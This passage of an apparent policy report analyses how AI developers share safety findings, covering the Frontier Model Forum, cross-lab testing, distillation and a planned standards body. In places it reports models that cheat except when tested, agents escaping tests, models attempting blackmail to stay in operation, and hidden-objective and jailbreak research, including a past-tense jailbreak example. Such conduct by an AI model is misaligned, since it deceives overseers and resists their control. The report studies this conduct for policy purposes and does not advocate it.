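Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible. The threat had made students contribute but had not built trust among them. Contributions to an AI exchange could fall in the same way if its members expected it to close soon, for example because a government body was about to replace it.

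The timing of penalties mattered in a later experiment too. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, students could expel members only once, after round 5 of 15. Some groups could also vote to punish the remaining members after round 10, and this extra threat raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

### Starting with small penalties

In the Brown experiment, students who received some votes for expulsion, but too few to be expelled, took them as a warning and contributed more in the next round.

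The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a broader case for graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, and found that graduated sanctions were common among those that lasted. Offenders learn from a mild first penalty that others have noticed, and everyone else is reassured that the rules still apply. Starting small also avoids driving out somebody who made an honest mistake or broke a rule in an emergency.

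Small penalties can be more credible than expulsion. Suppose the club suspends firm A for one year for withholding half its findings. Each of the other firms loses 5 findings during that year. If A then shares everything, each receives 5 more findings a year than before the suspension and so makes up the loss within a year of A's return.

The penalty still has to outweigh what A gained. A gains 2.5 a year by withholding half its findings, and in a year's suspension it loses the 5 it would have netted as an honest member. A one-year suspension therefore cancels the gain from two years of cheating. If the club takes more than two years to catch A, it needs a longer suspension or a fine, which some credit bureaus use.

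INPO's procedure follows Ostrom's pattern of graduated penalties, but it can be slow. At Peach Bottom, more than two and a half years passed between the first clear warning to the chief executive and Pate's briefing of the board's committee. A club that uses graduated penalties needs deadlines for moving from one to the next, because otherwise a stubborn member can delay for years by promising to improve.

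### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

INPO has less influence over companies that do not yet need insurance for a working plant. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One company told Camacho that it was too early to commit to a system built around larger reactors. Competition is another obstacle. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Gallier (2026) asked Place, an INPO executive, whether rivalry between reactor developers was making cooperation harder. Place answered that the developers understandably wanted to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was preparing confidentiality agreements so that they could talk.

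AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the old utilities, since they compete directly and have valuable designs to protect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a law that would give them something like NEIL. A few major developers would have to buy insurance against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies typically exclude. Ideally they would buy it from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

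The insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research that would help them all. It could also make sharing safety findings a condition of cover. Expulsion would then cost a firm more than its rivals' findings. If it also costs the firm *H* a year in lost business or higher premiums, the condition for sharing becomes

δ^*L* ≥ *K*/(*V* + *H*).

With *H* at 10 and a disclosure cost of 0.5, the δ needed to deter firm A from withholding for four years falls from 0.84 to 0.71. At a disclosure cost of 1.2, firm A would otherwise leave the club, but it might now share because it would lose 2 a year by staying and 10 by leaving.

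A mutual could also punish large members more credibly than an information club can. When a mutual raises firm A's premium, the other members benefit from the extra money, whereas when a club expels A, they lose its findings. Because members gain when a rival's premium rises, they might be too keen to penalise it, so the mutual would need independent inspectors to set the scores.

Critics doubt that insurers reduce accidents as often as supporters claim. Being insured can make a firm less careful, which is also a risk with the insurance proposed for FS-ISAC. Trout discusses cases, collected by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in which insurers failed to prevent this. Some insurers charged too little in order to win customers, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since used the record of cyber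 insurance to argue that insurance can make AI safer only to a limited extent.

A single compulsory mutual would have no rival insurers to undercut, but it would not make AI risks easier to price. Reactors run for decades, and INPO has more than 40 years of data on them. AI developers replace their models within months and have had few serious accidents, so premiums would have to depend mainly on inspectors' judgement, as INPO's scores do. NEIL could rely on INPO's inspections, but a mutual for AI developers would first have to build an inspection service and persuade its members to open their test records to it.

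Insurance could also make developers less willing to share. If reporting a near miss raised a firm's premium by 0.7, a disclosure cost of 0.5 would become 1.2, the level at which the club of five collapsed. The insurer could avoid this by raising premiums only for failures that its inspectors found and the firm had not reported. But it would then be ignoring some of its best evidence about which developers are likely to have an accident.

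## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement among AI developers

Six AI developers already exchange safety findings, although they have no mutual insurer and no published penalty for withholding findings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the announcements listed in the Forum's *Publications*. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain dangers of frontier AI.

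The Frontier Model Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried out briefings on material that members had already published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

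### What members may share and how they may use it

A finding has to belong to one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who the attackers are and how they work.
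- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profiles of attackers and signs of a break-in |
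| Safe development of models | Artificial training examples that close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Countermeasures planned in advance for a particular threat |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and staged attacks on a model |
| Safeguards | Defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Research that supports responsible development and independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures |
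| Monitoring and detection | Systems that notice odd behaviour, intruders or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

These headings would let a developer use almost any finding to make its own models safer, but none mentions passing one on to a government, a customer or the press.

The Forum describes the channel as secure and confidential, with legal terms that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Its public accounts leave out who at each firm can open a finding and whether recipients learn which member sent it. The legal position may be less settled than the Forum suggests. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

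### The Forum as a club

Meserole named the same six members in June 2026 and said all were party to the agreement. In November, the Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks, and its announcement quoted executives from five members but nobody from Meta. That is weak evidence that Meta had left, and the Forum's list of announcements up to September includes no departure.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must have a record of safety work and show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum's *Membership*, a 2024 version of the criteria, adds that members must take part in workshops and other activities and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

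If those three years ran from the date of joining, the four founders' commitment ended in July 2026. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A member that doubts the club will last has less reason to fear losing its membership, though none of this means that a founder intends to leave.

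The Forum has published very little about the rules that decide whether members can free-ride.

| Rule | What the Forum has made public |
|---|---|
| Duty to contribute findings | Sharing is voluntary; the duty to take part in activities does not mention findings |
| Minimum amount or quality | Nothing |
| Tiers | No tiers of access; each member has one seat on the board |
| Deadlines | Nothing |
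| Audits of what members share | Nothing |
| Suspension or expulsion | Nothing |

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, which may contain any of these rules. It could publish the rules and still keep the findings secret. British credit bureaus, ORX and INPO all handle confidential records, yet outsiders can read how they enforce contributions.

Judging only by the public terms, a developer could pay its fees, read everything and share nothing, as a bank can at FS-ISAC. A silent member would be easier to spot among six than among thousands, and fear of embarrassment may push members to share even if no rule requires it. Meserole also calls the arrangement a "side agreement" to membership. If the Forum can remove a firm from the exchange but keep it as a member, it has a milder penalty than expulsion.

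Inspections like INPO's would need far more money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, or about $500,000 per member, while INPO spends about $5 million per member. INPO's board is mostly chief executives. The Forum's six directors are mostly heads of policy or public affairs, who may find it harder to make a reluctant engineering team hand over its records.

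### What members shared in the first year

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, this sharing supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity.

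By May the Frontier Model Forum had made the stronger claim that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement and no count of findings in either account.

A collection of jailbreaks could be valuable or almost worthless. A firm might hand over thousands of prompts that it blocked long ago, though some of them may still work on a rival's model. To tell the difference, an outsider would need at least these figures:

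- how many findings the members shared, and how unevenly
- how many days passed between discovery and sharing
- how many findings were new to the firms that received them
- how many led a recipient to change a model, a test or a safeguard.

The Forum could publish most of this without identifying any member. Suppose the six members shared 60 findings in a year. If each supplied 10, the median contribution would be 10. If one supplied 55 and the other five supplied one each, the median would be 1. Publishing the total and the median would therefore reveal the imbalance without naming the firm that supplied most of the findings.

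Those figures would still not show what members withheld. California alleges that OpenAI did not publish most of its loss-of-control incidents, and nobody outside the exchange knows how many of those unpublished incidents it reported to the Forum.

It is also unclear when members warn each other. Anthropic had found its first three break-ins by July 24, 2026, and reported them publicly on July 30. A private warning could have given the other five members a head start of up to six days in searching their own records, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic sent one.

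### Whether a misaligned model counts

The agreement is best suited to findings that firms have little reason to hide. Outsiders discover many jailbreaks, and some post them online. Attackers who try to break into models are a common enemy of developers, as hackers are of banks. For such findings, the harm to a firm from disclosing may well be smaller than the safety spillover, in which case members will share without any give-to-get rule. The Forum's early results are consistent with this.

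A developer has more to lose by revealing that it ignored a warning or that an unreleased model has a problem. For example, it might find during training that a model cheats except when it detects a test. Such a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

A model's tendency to deceive its developer does not fit the "threats" category, which covers attacks on models rather than harm that models do. Nor does it clearly fit "capabilities of concern", which covers what a model *can* do, because a model may be inclined to deceive without being very good at it. The tendency does fit the wording of "vulnerabilities", since it is a flaw that compromises the model's safety and intended working, but all the Forum's examples in that category involve somebody attacking or tricking the model. The brief mentions loss of control among the risks of frontier AI, which favours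 reading the category broadly.

The summer's break-ins fit the categories better, because they showed that the agents had a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the lessons most useful to a rival concerned impossible tasks, monitoring that nobody had switched on and an internet connection left open by mistake. These are faults in how a company runs its tests, and it is unclear whether they count as vulnerabilities of a model.

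Sharing is voluntary, but the categories matter because they determine which disclosures the agreement covers. A company lawyer who is unsure whether a finding qualifies has an easy reason to withhold it. The Forum could remove the doubt by adding a category for models that misbehave without being attacked. The list of permitted uses could stay the same because it already includes monitoring for odd behaviour and closing known safety gaps.

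### The argument for a narrow scope

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. In its view, well-defined categories bring together the teams that build the technical fixes and give them information they can act on. A vague mandate could give them too many low-value reports, or leave nobody assigned to read a serious warning. Members are more likely to keep taking part if they find the exchange useful. Meserole made the same case to Congress when he urged channels to favour useful information over volume.

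The Cyber Threat Alliance found that one indicator revealed more about a criminal campaign than 100 others. But the Forum's categories only restrict what a finding can be about and set no standard for its quality. A member could send ten thousand old jailbreaks within the agreed scope, while a single account of how agents escaped from a test might fall outside it.

The Forum wants more participants. In February it planned to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers, and it was still working on this in May. It also wants to explore sharing with governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has not named an outside participant or said what one must pay or contribute. If outside participants can read findings without a board seat or full dues, the Forum will in effect have a second tier of participants.

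A guest would also have to act on the information it received. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a warning that Barton-Cooper sent in October 2025 to SpaceXAI, which is not a Forum member. The warning concerned a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, and included partly redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

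### Whether anyone outside can check

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the Forum's exchange but want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. They point out that developers may avoid keeping records of their models' dangers because these could help someone sue them. Because the agreement is voluntary and confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening. The Forum also plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

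They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from outside researchers, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish how long each one took to fix them. A US centre has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws in this way since 1988. The clearinghouse would learn about a developer's internal discoveries only if the developer reported them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in more outside testing and experience of how firms respond to it.

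An episode in June 2026 shows how little outsiders can see. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a fellow Forum member and major investor in Anthropic, told US officials two days later that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies also called officials. By the night of June 12, the government had imposed export controls and Anthropic had switched the model off for all users.

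Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models would have given similar answers. White House adviser David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

The Forum's first example of what members should share is a jailbreak, but neither report mentions the Forum's channel. Amazon may have warned Anthropic there first, or may not have used it at all. The limits on use would not have stopped Amazon from going to the government, because they cover information a member receives through the exchange, and Amazon found this jailbreak itself. Still, developers deciding whether to tell rivals about their own models' weaknesses have now seen how much damage a rival can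 do in two days.

Outsiders can at least test how well members' safeguards work. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood its attacks, but that it had broken the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google helped found the Forum, so more than a year of sharing information had not brought every member up to the same standard.

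More recent models still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November. These results cannot show who is free-riding, because Google may have received its rivals' best defences and decided against using them, or the rivals may never have sent them.

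In its May brief, the Forum promised further updates on the exchange over the coming months, but its list of publications had none by September. Its November announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, did not report on the exchange either. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the release. The framework rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is accepting public comments until December 21.

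A common scale could help distinguish serious contributions to the exchange from trivial ones, at least for cyber jailbreaks, but a jailbreak's danger to the public is a poor measure of how much a rival gains from hearing about it. In a similar draft scale that Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If the Forum awarded points this way, a member would earn more for a jailbreak its rivals could already read about online than for an equally powerful one that only it knew about.

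## Separating safety findings from capability secrets

Jailbreaks are among the easiest findings for a developer to share because they reveal little about how the model was built. Many other safety findings reveal information that helps rivals catch up. A report that an unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks reveals how capable the model is. An explanation of why a model learned to cheat describes the data and rewards its developer used in training.

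Some safety methods also improve the product. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay about unpublished work at AI companies, gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which it describes as a safety technique that ended up making chatbots profitable. The essay also cites a 2025 interview study of self-driving car companies, in which staff worried that the way they collected and labelled data would reveal how their driving software worked.

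A developer can remove the sensitive parts of a report before sharing it, but this helps only if it reduces the harm from disclosure more than it reduces the report's usefulness. Suppose sharing a full report would benefit the other firms by a total of 4 and harm its owner by 6. If sharing an edited version would benefit them by 3 and harm the owner by 1, it does more good than harm. If the benefit is only 0.5 and the harm is still 1, the firms as a group are better off not sharing it.

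### Four findings, from easiest to hardest to separate

One jailbreak puts a harmful request in the past tense. A model that refuses to explain how to hide a filthy restaurant kitchen from a health inspector may explain how restaurant owners did it in the past. When OpenAI (2025) tested this jailbreak, it worked on some models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can share the wording and remove the harmful answers, the model's name and how often the jailbreak worked. The recipient then doesn't know how serious the problem was for the other firm, but it can try the wording on its own models the same day. The defence is harder to share. OpenAI's o3 resisted the jailbreak better than the Claude models did, but explaining why might reveal how OpenAI trained it.

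Suppose a developer builds software that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be escaping from a test. The developer can share the list of warning signs but withhold the real reasoning it used to tune the software, which is valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses one Chinese developer, Moonshot, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and another, DeepSeek, of prompting Claude to write out reasoning that could serve as training data.

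Without those examples, the recipient has to tune the software on its own. If the original monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs, 100,000 such runs produce about 100 false alarms. The recipient's agents may write differently, and if the rate rises to 2%, its staff will face about 2,000 for the same number of runs.

Suppose an evaluation finds that an unreleased model solves 45 of 60 cyberattack tasks, while the best public model solves 20. The developer could share the tasks and report only that some model in testing has passed a danger threshold, withholding the score and its own name. Rivals could then test their own models, but they would not know how far ahead the other model was or how soon they needed better defences. In a club of six firms, they might still guess whose model it was.

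Waiting until release to share findings would avoid most of the commercial cost, but the findings would no longer give early warning. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers can put the public at risk while still building a model in secret, so testing just before release comes too late.

Developers' promises about such results leave them a lot of discretion over what to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. The information "may include" evaluation results, subject to concerns about proprietary information, and the company "may also consider" telling other organisations. The plan scored 50% for information sharing because of its vague wording.

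Suppose a model starts cheating on programming tasks, and its developer traces the habit to 40,000 training exercises whose automatic grader accepted fake solutions. To protect its training methods, the developer could share this finding without saying where the exercises came from, at what stage of training it used them or how the grader was designed. The recipient would learn that models cheat when graders are easy to fool, which it almost certainly knew already, but not which of its own exercises to check.

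Training data strongly affect how a model behaves, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually limit what they reveal about those data, for reasons that include intellectual property, competition and security. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, neither of which a rival could do with only an edited summary.

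A developer can sometimes share a safety finding without revealing secrets by reproducing the failure in a separate experiment that contains none. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating but added instructions that asked for the cheating. The model did not pick up the habit. Rivals can try that remedy without seeing the data behind any Claude product, though they cannot be sure it will work on a much larger model. Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers could jointly build models for safety testing. They could use such a model to demonstrate failures to one another.

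### What OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and each firm switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both firms published their results on August 27.

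The table combines OpenAI's report with an unofficial summary of Anthropic's, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Strengths | Followed a developer's instructions when users tried to override them | o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
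| Weaknesses | Fell for some jailbreaks; declined up to 70% of questions in tests for made-up facts | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs and bioweapons |

The summary also reports that every model Anthropic tested, from either company, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if a simulated scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong reason.

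An API gives a tester a model's answers, but not its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore see how each other's models misbehaved but had little chance of finding out why. Some of Anthropic's tests also required writing the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not allow outsiders to do. The firms did not test unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out, and answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model.

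OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and did not name any fixes it made because of them. It did, however, discover a fault in its own automatic grader by testing Claude. The grader had scored the Claude models slightly below o3 on a set of jailbreaks, but staff who read the answers found that most of the gap came from grading errors. Claude often declined a request by changing the subject, and the grader sometimes counted this as a failure. A developer that tests only its own models could easily miss such a fault.

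The exercise carried some commercial risk. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the firms thought the results would help businesses choose between models, so each had let its rival publish criticism that customers might act on. But anyone with an account could already test the same models, though less thoroughly. So although the exercise is good evidence that rivals will examine each other's products, it gives little reason to think they will reveal what they know about their own.

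### Why rivals share signs of copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms forbid competitors from distilling those models.

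Anthropic had published its evidence in February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

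Copiers also spread their requests across several American companies so that no single one sees the whole campaign, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Suppose a copier sends 10,000 similar requests a day to each of three developers, and each developer investigates linked accounts only when they send more than 20,000 a day. None of them will investigate. But if they compare payment details and find that the same customer is behind all the accounts, they can count 30,000 requests and act. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was responsible.

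A suspicious payment method or internet address reveals nothing about how Claude works, so Anthropic loses very little by sharing it. The safety spillover is large, and much of the benefit is commercial. If Anthropic warns Google about a developer that is copying their models and Google blocks it, the developer's next model will probably be worse, and Anthropic will face a weaker competitor. Anthropic therefore gains by sharing even if Google never shares anything in return.

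Distillation is also a safety risk, because malicious actors could use it to reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). But the companies would have a strong reason to stop copying even if it were safe, so their cooperation here is weak evidence of whether they would share an embarrassing failure in their own training.

The companies also seem to keep their detection methods private. Anthropic said it shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, but it publicly described its detection software only in outline. A fuller description could have helped the copiers avoid detection.

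### Arrow's information paradox

Developers could in principle sell each other the findings that are too valuable to give away, but information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay for it afterward.

Suppose firm A has a training method that reduces cheating, and disclosing it would cost A 3. The method is worth 8 to firm B if B doesn't already use something similar, and nothing if it does. B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the method is new to it, so it will offer at most 2. A refuses, although both would gain from a sale at 5 if the method is new to B. If A explains the method first to prove its worth, B can use it without paying.

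A secrecy contract helps only a little, because B can claim that its own researchers had already thought of the method, and A would need B's records to prove otherwise. A vague description is safer for A, but some findings are useful even when described vaguely. OpenAI's brief July statement about the Hugging Face break-in gave Anthropic enough to start its search, so it would have been a poor way to sell the finding.

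A give-to-get rule avoids some of this haggling because members agree to exchange findings in general instead of pricing each one. They still have to trust that the others' findings will be worth having. A neutral expert could also read A's method, compare it with what B already does and tell B only whether the method would be new. B could then safely offer up to 8. The expert would have to understand both firms' training well enough to judge, and each firm would have to trust the expert with its secrets.

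### Can a firm use a finding only for safety?

The Forum lets members use the information they receive only for listed safety purposes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends similar restrictions for sharing arrangements in general, along with enforceable handling rules, tiers of access and a scope that separates safety work from product coordination. Such rules can stop an employee from forwarding a file or copying code into a product, but they can't make the employee forget what they read.

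Suppose an engineer plans to try a training method, then reads that a rival spent four months on it and that it taught the rival's model to deceive people. She drops the plan. Her decision makes her company's model safer and also saves the company four months in the race to release it. She has broken no rule, because the same decision serves both safety and commercial purposes.

Rivals can disagree about the purpose of an activity even when it is recorded. On August 1, 2025, less than four weeks before the joint results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms ban using Claude to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models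 on coding, creative writing and dangerous requests. OpenAI replied that this was standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the firms were left disagreeing about which uses counted as benchmarking and which as product development.

A clean team is a stricter safeguard. It is a small group, sometimes of outside advisers, that companies planning a merger often appoint to read the other side's sensitive records and pass on only conclusions. Its members take no part in decisions where the information would give their own company an advantage. An AI company's clean team could read the full account of a rival's accident and tell colleagues to remove impossible tasks from their tests, which they could do without knowing anything else about the rival.

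A clean team works when the lesson fits into a simple instruction. It works badly for a fault in training, because usually only the people who train a model can judge whether it has the same fault. The clean team must either consult them, which means explaining what to look for, or risk misunderstanding the finding.

Clean team members also need to stay away from model development long enough for the secrets to lose their value. That may take only a year or two in AI, but few talented researchers would agree to spend even a year away from their main work, and a small developer may have nobody to spare.

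Such precautions make more sense if the information would otherwise stay secret. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway. If so, a developer that refuses to share a finding may be protecting a lead of only a few months.

### Why safety research stays unpublished

The essay uses "safety hoarding" to mean keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. A developer may want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before its rivals if the law becomes stricter. It may also have found a safeguard it considers too expensive to use, and publishing it would invite people to ask why the developer's products lack it.

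Evidence about what happens inside the companies is mostly anecdotal:

- **OpenAI:** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Another, Steven Adler, described resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extinction risks. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on such risks does come out.
- **Google DeepMind:** The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said it had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.
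- **Anthropic:** A lead researcher said that staff were generally very free to publish, but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The essay's author is confident that the companies keep some safety research private but much less sure why. Lack of time may explain most of it, since busy teams have little reason to write up small engineering improvements. The companies also publish work they could have kept private. Anthropic, for example, has released a free tool for testing models for misbehaviour, research on filtering dangerous material out of training data, and unflattering findings about Claude. One reader of the essay thought news coverage of those findings had punished Anthropic for being open, which would give other developers a reason to stay quiet.

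Another reader doubted that customers would reward companies for hoarding safety findings. A business might pay more for a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever supplier the business had chosen. That seems right for the most extreme risks, but the same method may reduce both everyday mistakes and catastrophic risk. A technique that stops agents from secretly using a customer's computers for their own tasks saves the customer money, and it might also prevent a catastrophe.

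Publishing safety findings can also be dangerous, even when they don't reveal a working jailbreak. A description of how a monitor works may help someone evade it. Some researchers worry that models trained on published accounts of AI misbehaviour could learn to imitate it.

The danger of misuse is a good reason not to publish a finding, but a much weaker reason to keep it from five other developers under a confidentiality agreement. A firm that withholds a jailbreak even from them probably has another motive, or doubts that they can keep a secret.

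The same test doesn't work for safety research that also makes models more capable. Scalable oversight, for example, develops ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult to check unaided, but it can also help developers train stronger models. A developer may sincerely believe that sharing it with a rival would speed up a dangerous race. Secrecy would also protect the developer's lead, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. The essay suggests letting independent auditors read a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. They could at least judge whether the research is as dangerous as the company believes.

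## The 2026 plan for a joint AI standards body, and its antitrust limits

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to certify outside auditors. It would also set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). If members can read each other's incident reports, the authority would be a second safety data exchange alongside the Frontier Model Forum's, with three of the largest developers writing the rules.

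### A self-regulator modelled on the stockbrokers' one

The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

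Thomas (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, recalls proposing a joint AI standards body in April. Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a federally supervised version. He wanted a board of independent technical experts, industry funding, and tests for cyber and biological threats developed with government agencies and national laboratories, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

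Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September they were going ahead without it, and The Information reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

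Without a regulator in the SEC's role, the plan lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its decisions to refuse or expel a member. An AI developer could ignore a purely private authority, and an applicant rejected by the founders could appeal only to a court.

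Stan wrote that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers. The reports on the plan also gave no definition of an incident, no deadline and no list of who would read incident reports. The Chinese news service 财联社 noted in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that it was also unclear whether the wider industry would accept the body and how it would divide the work with government.

### What the founders gain by writing the entry rule

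Lenders that own a credit bureau tend to stop admitting new lenders once the added competition would hurt them more than the new lenders' records would help. The founders of an AI standards body would have the same incentive to keep rivals out, and they could also discourage rivals without rejecting any.

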